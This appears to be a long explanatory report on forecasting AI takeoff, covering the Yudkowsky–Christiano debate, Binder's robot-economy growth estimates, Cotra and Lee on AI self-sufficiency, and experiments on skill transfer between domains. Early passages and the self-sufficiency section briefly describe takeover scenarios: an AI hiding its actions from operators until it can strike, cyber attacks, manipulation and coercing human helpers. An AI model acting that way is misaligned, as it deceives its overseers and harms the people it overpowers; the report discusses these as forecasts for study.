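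In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that better technology does not bring proportionately better thinking, and better thinking does not bring proportionately larger effects. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played. Christiano suspected that the trend would look smooth to anyone who accounted for spending, since DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that single programmers used to work on. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could transform the world, so nobody could produce a surprising jump just by spending more.

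Yudkowsky also sees thresholds in an AI's environment. If an AI can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, they would catch it, so it will wait to strike until it can hide everything. An AI that can drive a car has little effect if officials keep it off the road. He therefore expects law and bureaucracy to hold world output close to its trend until an AI is capable enough to get around them. Even flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. He adds that governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and letting people build houses, but choose not to.

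Yudkowsky's third argument concerns feedback. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Starting from a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, so a slightly weaker predecessor would give little warning.

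Christiano accepts the feedback but expects it to start slowly. He suggested that once AI doubles the overall speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers held up the whole process, Christiano replied that his prediction would then have failed. He also thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

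### Chimpanzees, proteins and vaccines

Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, which he says has at least 95% of humans' brain technology but does not get 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers will select AI for that. Ngo adds, in the document he and Yudkowsky discussed, that human brains gave humans such a large advantage because people could pass on knowledge and build on it. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they cannot gain as much from it later.

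The example shows that a modest change in a brain can unlock many skills at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. But AI has become useful before reaching the human level, while the example suggests it should be nearly useless until then. In 2021 Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and eventually a large speed-up in programming. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Those companies' systems still cannot do many ordinary jobs. A later jump in ability remains possible, but it would start from AI that is already valuable.

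AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, supports part of each man's view. Yudkowsky points out that the second version, unlike the first, was good enough to start replacing other methods. That is a real threshold, because biologists have little use for a prediction they cannot trust. But the first version appeared two years before the second, which is about the kind of warning Christiano expects. By Yudkowsky's own account, neither version had much effect on the wider world.

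Yudkowsky's vaccine example is better evidence that thresholds can hold back output. He says that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". If a vaccine takes 300 days to reach the public and design takes one of them, an AI that designs it instantly saves a third of one per cent of the time. But some of the other 299 days are not bureaucratic, because researchers have to wait to see which volunteers fall ill and factories have to make the doses. Yudkowsky complained that rich countries were not hurrying to build more vaccine factories. An AI that got around every regulator would still need those factories, or some new way of making things.

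### What the spread of AI shows so far

In 2021 Christiano expected that, in the years before takeoff, Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and chip makers would expand so fast that they drove up the prices of their supplies. Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep much of this out of GDP, although he granted that the spending itself might add hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He noted that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel.

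Binder writes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But he finds today's AI agents clumsy, and compares Claude running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand.

Growth has not taken off. By Binder's account, physical output still doubles only once every few decades, far slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition. In a widely cited analysis, a Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, though Binder objects that the analysis essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities.

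Yudkowsky would expect this mixture of quick adoption and ordinary growth, and so would Christiano if the period of rapid growth has not begun. What we can conclude from it depends on when extremely powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2028, there would be no time for output to double over four years first, and Yudkowsky would have been right about growth. If it arrived in 2045, we could infer very little from the growth rate of 2026. We also can't tell from ordinary growth what is holding AI back. The systems may not be good enough, or, as Yudkowsky would suspect, rules and habits may keep companies from using them well. And an AI would not need wide business adoption to break into military networks.

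### How fast robots could build more robots

The current economy cannot grow very fast because more factories are of little use without more workers. If AI could do all human work, companies could manufacture workers too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes AI can do any job a person can, at a competitive cost, but that no other technology improves.

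A simplified example of the method is an economy that makes only one thing, machines that can build copies of themselves. Machines worth $100 produce $90 worth of new machines a year. Production uses up $40 of that output as materials, and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $40 adds to the stock, which grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years.

Binder does the same calculation for about 400 industries, as he explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. He uses US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, the equation is:

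(I − A − D)x = gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment and buildings it needs. The equation sets the output left over for expansion, on the left, equal to what expansion requires, on the right. The solution in which every industry has a positive output gives the highest growth rate the economy can sustain.

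Robots and computers are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot working around the clock at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories running at their current intensity. The following estimates assume that factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency.

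| What the estimate includes | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, with all output reinvested | About 10 months |
| Costlier mining and energy, and delays in construction | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | About 2.2 years |

These figures apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods for rapid growth. The US economy would first have to shift from consumer goods and services toward machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models this shift, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. If half of all output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to become useful, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If the rest of the world followed a similar path, this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though it begins with AI that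 can already do every job.

Other researchers who assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought in 2025, have reached similar answers. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Binder's follow-ups change the estimate in both directions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds ways to go faster, such as omitting equipment that only human workers need, while *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

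The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of full automation. Binder says that current AI is not close to meeting it, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that a few tasks AI can't do would matter less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works only if people can get to the right places and learn the work, and a miner in Chile cannot easily become a chip engineer in Taiwan.

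Binder also doubts that regulation would stop the expansion, because a country that refused robots would watch its neighbours grow rich. Yudkowsky's point about open borders is a fair reply, since governments already turn down enormous gains. But robots would bring military power as well as wealth. If an economy with robots doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead could make four times as many weapons as its rival. A government willing to forgo the wealth may still adopt robots to defend itself.

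Even on Binder's figures, the industrial route takes years after AI can do every job, but an AI that capable could attempt cyber attacks or manipulation from the first day. His estimates are therefore much more useful for predicting when AI could outproduce the rest of the world than for predicting the earliest date of a decisive act.

### AI that could keep itself going

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient if it would run the mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops it depends on, and keep expanding its population without human labour or advice. She thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance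 within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is that humanoid robots have bad brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. His favourite comparison is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years ago he saw them working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

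The number of robots needed matters too. Cotra says manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee envisions 100 million to a billion reliable robots, and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach that number from a working prototype. Cotra's forecast is easier to defend if a few million robots are enough, if production more than doubles each year, or if AI finds a substitute for robots, perhaps tiny biological machines.

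Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, know-how that experienced workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this know-how by then, because automating chip production is so profitable. She also expects AI to become better at learning unfamiliar work from textbooks and experiments.

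In 2021, the researcher Carl Shulman gave another estimate of how long lost know-how takes to recover. In comments on the document by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he and Yudkowsky were discussing whether governments could stop dangerous AI by controlling chips. Advanced chips depend on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if aliens carried off some of ASML's staff. Shulman widened the question to include the company's suppliers and guessed that the world would take between two and ten years to rebuild the capacity. Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

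ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to produce chips, relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its most advanced machines has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Shulman noted that China had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own chip industry and was still behind. He thought a trillion dollars would give it a much better chance, but that money alone could not quickly replace the experts and their networks of suppliers.

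For an AI without human help, such a delay could be fatal, because its existing chips would be wearing out while it learned to make new ones. If the chips lasted five years, it could survive a two-year gap in production but not a ten-year gap, unless it had stockpiled chips or learned the work beforehand. The same problem matters for Binder's growth rates. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that chip production might be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail. His tables record the dollar value of the machinery an industry uses, so they cannot show how long a newcomer would take to learn to run it.

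AI could become dangerous well before it can operate without people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to identify them and track how the number changes. She thinks a large AI population might eventually need only thousands of people, who could do unskilled work while an AI gave them instructions through earpieces. A takeover could then succeed with a fairly small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee thinks the number will stay much higher, because the last 1% of the work is scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world, and someone has to be there to do it.

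## Judging whether skill in one domain carries over to another

Transfer is improvement in one domain that comes from training or skill in another. For example, a model trained to prove theorems far better than before might also get better at drafting contracts or running a laboratory. The more transfer forecasters expect, the more they can treat AI's mathematical results in 2026 as a sign that other abilities will soon follow.

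People expect more or less transfer depending mostly on why they think AI abilities are uneven. Researchers have attributed the unevenness to a general core of intelligence, to human evolution, and to how easily a machine can check the work. Others see a common factor in test scores, which suggests that abilities are less separate than they look.

### A general core

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that this estimate was predictably biased, because people who don't know what proving a theorem takes will imagine that the skill is more separate from other skills than it is. He used the example of hand axes to warn that a prover that reasons as humans do might also be good at manipulating people.

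As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. *A central AI alignment problem* gives the similar example that humans reached the Moon without first going through many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Yudkowsky also compared related tasks to driving cars of different colours. Any training that produces a good driver of red cars will also produce a good driver of blue cars, whether or not anyone wants one.

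If he is right, an AI that acquires the core in one demanding domain should become good at many others with little extra training. Yudkowsky thought language models had already supported his view over that of the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected developers to train systems separately for many domains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler design than Yudkowsky expected such a general system to need.

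But Yudkowsky allowed for an exception, a shallow prover that relies on memory and search. This makes his account hard to test against the proofs of 2026. He can say that Claude has the core if its other abilities soon catch up with its mathematics, and that it proved the Riemann hypothesis by shallower means if they don't. The account gives a forecast only if someone says in advance which tasks a shallow system cannot do. He did this for nanomachinery but for little else.

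The human brain is also weaker evidence for carry-over between domains than it seems. Evolution never selected for proving theorems, so humans must prove them with machinery that evolved for something else. Engineers can select for theorem-proving directly, so they may find a different way to build a prover. Ngo also pointed to the "genomic bottleneck", and Yudkowsky agreed. Genes carry too little information to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn it again, which favours general learners. Neural networks don't face this pressure, because developers can copy everything a network has learned.

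#### Why humans outdid chimpanzees

The general-core account gets much of its appeal from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which looks like the work of one decisive improvement in thinking. Ngo doubted that there was one. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two species separated too recently for a major new algorithm to seem likely. He attributed the gap to three differences:

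- Humans have bigger brains, by a factor of three or four.
- Small changes in motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, make humans much better at learning from others.
- Humans grow up in a rich culture, so there is a lot to learn.

On this view, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but nothing directs it at the skills that an economy rewards. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) adds that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at some video games, including ones with complex mazes. These strengths don't fit very well with a single scale of intelligence.

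Ngo's explanation leads to a different forecast. He predicted that real-world tasks would be about as hard for an AI trained only to answer questions, and as good at that as a human, as science is for chimpanzees. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, doubted this because she thought predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Nobody has tested Ngo's prediction cleanly, because companies now train their models both to answer questions and to act. He also predicted that chimpanzees with human-like motivation and a human upbringing could do many manual jobs. The closest evidence comes from a few apes raised in human families, such as Washoe, and he called those results moderately impressive but very uncertain.

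Carl Shulman suggested how a small improvement could have large effects without any new core. Suppose a project needs 100 correct steps in a row. A mind that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such projects, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. A modest gain in reliability would therefore look like a leap at once in programming, engineering, strategy and any other domain that requires long chains of reasoning.

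### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec believed abstract thought only seems hard because humans have not yet mastered it.

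Age can't be the whole explanation, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than any animal does. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) therefore adds a second condition, that a skill must also be highly valuable for survival and reproduction. Communicating well brings an animal little advantage if the rest of its species communicates badly, so evolution put little pressure on that skill until humans appeared.

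Erdil also argues against Moravec's claim that the brain stores a billion years of experience, because the genome is too small to pass on that experience in any detail. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to roughly 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400), more than 100,000 times too little to specify the connections. The genome can specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. Evolution could instead improve the learning method, along with the eyes, ears and hands.

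Erdil estimates that a human brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations in its first 30 years. Training the leading AI systems of 2024 already took more calculations than that, and far more data than a person takes in, so the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks it still does better. He expects these to be skills that are old and valuable in evolutionary terms.

Since nobody can measure evolutionary pressure directly, Erdil proposes a substitute, the gap between ordinary people and the best people after equal training. If evolution has selected strongly for a skill, nearly everyone should be good at it. One of his readers gave the example of a marathon, which the best runners finish in about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. A random person given 4.5 times a grandmaster's thinking time would still lose at chess. By this measure,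 machines should master chess before walking, as they did.

On this basis, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novel-writing, composing and parts of senior management. He expected it to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

#### The objection that nobody tested it

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive power. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks and compared how hard they are for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, because they are boring. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they are hopeless.

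Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Difficulty for people is then unrelated to difficulty for AI. If researchers drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so Moravec's paradox appears to be a general rule.

He also points out that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Robotics could change as suddenly, so he calls it false comfort to assume that physical jobs are safe for a long time.

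This objection shows that the paradox isn't a general law, but it is weaker against Erdil, who named particular occupations in advance. His forecasts for mathematics and software have done well, but machines can also check proofs and programs easily, which could explain the same successes. Novels are a better test because the two explanations predict different outcomes. Erdil puts novel writing in the early group because it is recent in evolutionary terms, talent varies enormously and there is plenty of text to learn from. If easy checking explains the successes, novels should come later, since no program can reliably tell a good novel from a bad one.

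### Cheap checking

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and its developers adjust it towards behaviour that scores well. When a program can do the scoring, a common version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, say eight.
2. A checking program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
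3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. (The usual method then rescales these figures.)
4. The program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text of the positive attempts more likely and the text of the negative ones less likely.
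5. It repeats this with thousands more problems.

Nobody has to read the attempts. But if all eight are wrong or all are right, every figure in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, thinks that whether a task can be verified is now the best predictor of whether AI will do it well. In a November 2025 essay, he wrote that for a model to practice a task effectively, it must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. For tasks that meet none of these conditions, such as planning a wedding, a model has to rely on whatever carries over from its other training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, likewise expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks.

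Wei also argues that a system can solve a famous open problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, without showing any ability to generalise. Engineers normally worry that a system has fitted itself too closely to its practice problems and will fail on new ones, but this doesn't matter for a problem that only needs to be solved once.

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported in April 2026 that Karpathy saw larger gains in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting. For novels, the evidence so far favours the explanation based on how easily work can be checked over the one based on evolution. It isn't conclusive, because without a good way to score writing, improvement is also harder to notice.

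#### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton based a dated forecast on this account in 2025. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while still doing most office jobs worse than people. He estimated that superhuman mathematics was four to eight years away.

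Hilton argued that researchers have reached superhuman performance with fairly little effort wherever a machine can easily score the work, as in board games and video games. In four years AI had gone from struggling with school arithmetic to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought developers mainly needed two more things to go beyond human level. One was a way to generate endless problems of finely graded difficulty, which would keep step 3 above supplied with useful scores. The other was a reliable translator from ordinary mathematical writing into formal proofs, so that the model could not get flawed proofs past the checker. Neither seemed far beyond the language models of the time.

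For most other work, he expected a delay. An AI learning to run a small business might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Companies would eventually pay to collect such slow feedback, but building the means to do so could take two to five years or more. He also made a rough calculation from AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01% of world output. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years, and another tenfold rise in the following four would bring the share to only about 1% by 2033.

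About a year later Hilton wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. Other experts were revising their views too. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and was about to join OpenAI's safety team. He felt "quite confident" that AI would very soon be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do.

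These events support Hilton's forecast about mathematics, though they are happening earlier than he predicted. They don't show how long other work will lag behind. The delay of several years that he expected may start earlier and last just as long, or the same methods may shorten it. Hilton also set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and one reader suspected that his forecast depended heavily on this assumption.

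#### What cheap checking leaves out

Even when a task is easy to check, someone still has to train a model on it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The example is chess, where OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On this account, they improved because the training data changed, since the game was no easier to check than before.

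The line between checkable and uncheckable tasks can also move. One of Hilton's readers thought the Olympiad results probably came from AI that had learned to judge informal proofs. If AI can also judge less well-defined tasks, such as ordinary software engineering, it could improve at them almost as quickly as at mathematics. Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not driven the Olympiad results, but he expected known answers to remain important. In 2025, rumours circulated in the industry that OpenAI had a universal verifier that could score work in every domain. The Decoder noted in April 2026 that nothing concrete had shipped.

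### A general factor in test scores

The three explanations so far are about why abilities differ, but models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports how strong this tendency is across 15 benchmarks.

For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch takes the models that have scores on both, ranks them on each and compares the two rankings. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation without ties is:

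ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in coding and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in mathematics. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different types. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) similarly found positive correlations for all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks.

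Epoch also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. According to Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single sum accounts for about half. In human intelligence tests, psychologists find a general factor that accounts for a similar share of the variation, which *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* puts at 40 to 50%.

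Two scores can rise together without either affecting the other, so a joint rise does not show that AI has one underlying ability that improves everything. In the invented example below, separate teams provide the mathematics and translation training data for eight models, and nothing learned in one subject helps with the other. Four models were trained with little computing power and four with a lot.

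| Model | Computing power | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 20 | 20 |
| B | Low | 20 | 30 |
| C | Low | 30 | 20 |
| D | Low | 30 | 30 |
| E | High | 70 | 70 |
| F | High | 70 | 80 |
| G | High | 80 | 70 |
| H | High | 80 | 80 |

Among the low-power models, those that score 20 in mathematics average 25 in translation, and so do those that score 30. The correlation between the two scores is zero within this group and within the high-power group. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.96, and a principal component analysis would attribute 98% of the variation to one general factor, which is computing power. Giving model A more mathematics training would not improve its translation.

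Real benchmark data has the same problem. Epoch warns that ability rises with computing power and release date, so models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its scores on one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Epoch's analysis describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch found a hint that the world is contingent in a weaker second factor, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's models did well at acting on computers and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because the company had concentrated on coding. Claude's later success with the Riemann hypothesis shows that the weakness in mathematics was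 temporary, but that could have happened in either world.

The number of factors also depends on the data researchers use. Zhou notes that one group found three factors in language models and another found only one, and attributes such disagreements to the choice of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. None of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's general factor involves controlling a robot. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that adding people to the data creates another problem. Some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both.

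### Training on one domain and testing on another

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlation. Researchers train one model on a single domain and test it on other domains before and after. The model's design and original training stay the same, so any change in the other domains comes from the new training.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other tasks. To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers, and another by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions.

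| Test (% correct) | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Two copies of the model, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement, ended up about equally good at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged some of the model's other skills. Reinforcement probably did less harm because it changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less.

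Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in one number by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement copy, the result is about 80% on other reasoning tests and 29% on tests that need little reasoning. These figures overstate its transfer, because one planning test supplies almost nine-tenths of the gain on the reasoning tests. Its score on that test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a gain of more than 500% because the starting score was so low. The imitation copy improved just as much on that test, so the original model may simply have been bad at giving answers in the required form.

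#### Where the gains stop

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, obtained a less encouraging result. They compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11 points in mathematics and 6 in code but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and similar knowledge.

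Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems per copy. Training in mathematics helped with code but made the model worse at the knowledge tests. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects helped with mathematics but not with other knowledge-heavy subjects. As mathematics training went on, the gap between the gains in mathematics and the gains elsewhere widened and then levelled off.

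The two studies used models at different stages of training, which may explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues used a model that had only been through its initial training on text, while Hu and colleagues mostly used models that had already learned to reason or follow instructions. A model with only initial training can improve in many domains at once by learning to work step by step and state a clear answer, but a model that has already learned this can't get the same gain again.

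#### Mathematics gains more than it gives

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
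|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Of the four kinds of training, mathematics helped science the least. A model trained on science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points in science, but one trained in the reverse order ended up slightly better at science than a model trained on science alone.

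Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already read a lot of mathematics in its initial training, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use that knowledge. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 92,000 problems from six domains. Mathematics, code and science, which are common in the initial training text, benefited from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables needed training in their own domains to improve.

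Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the easy-checking account more directly. They trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. They trained another on open-ended chat requests, with replies scored by a second AI that had been trained on human preferences and had no access to correct answers. On MATH500, the original model scored 71.6%, the mathematics copy 79.8% and the chat copy 79.2%. On one test of conversation, the original model scored 4.3%, the mathematics copy 29.9% and the chat copy 61.2%.

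At this level, a model can get most of the benefit in mathematics without a checker. The checker mattered more on hard competition problems, where scores rose from 7.7% to 14.3% with it, while the chat copy scored 11.7%. It probably matters far more for research mathematics, where few people could judge an attempt by reading it.

Some of the apparent transfer in these studies is only better formatting. Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used the same starting model and the same mathematics test, yet before training the model scored about 40% in one study and 71.6% in the other. Much of Yang's 25-point gain could therefore come from how the test was set up. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims rose from 13% to 55% on MATH-500 after the imitation stage, largely because it had learned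 to put its answers where the marking program checks. Reinforcement then raised the score to 65%, and that gain is better evidence of transfer. Yin and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, which formatting can't explain.

None of the four accounts fits these experiments as it stands. If models had a strong general core, their performance should have improved in law and medicine along with mathematics, but Hu and colleagues found no sign of that. If only the ease of checking answers mattered, chat practice should not have improved mathematics. The results fit best with reasoning practice drawing out knowledge the model already has, especially in subjects common in its initial training text. This makes it harder to extrapolate from mathematics to other subjects, because mathematics seems to improve with nearly any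 kind of practice, while practice in mathematics seems to help other subjects less.

The experiments used small models and short training, and a much larger system might transfer more skill between domains. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of this in models of up to 32 billion parameters, where gains in the training domain grew faster than gains outside it. The leading companies train on many domains at once and do not publish single-domain comparisons, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's coding skill, for example, comes from training in mathematics.

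Some evidence suggests that skill can transfer towards physical work, at least when the training is itself about space. *TuringSpace* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) that required it to move and arrange objects on a screen. Its score for locating objects and free space in photographs of real scenes rose from 38.3% to 58.1%. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) went further by taking a model trained to reason about physical scenes and adding a component that produces movements, but the system still needed practice on robot data before it could control a simulated arm.

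## Testing reasoning models on physical tasks

In the autumn of 2026, several groups tested whether reasoning skill carries over to physical work by having leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, control robots. The models usually understood the task but often failed to pick things up.

### How a language model controls a robot

A language model produces text, so engineers need some way to turn that text into movement. One way is to have another system control the robot, as in SayCan, which Google researchers released in 2022. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that SayCan used a language model to split a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps like finding a rag. Separately trained controllers then carried out the steps.

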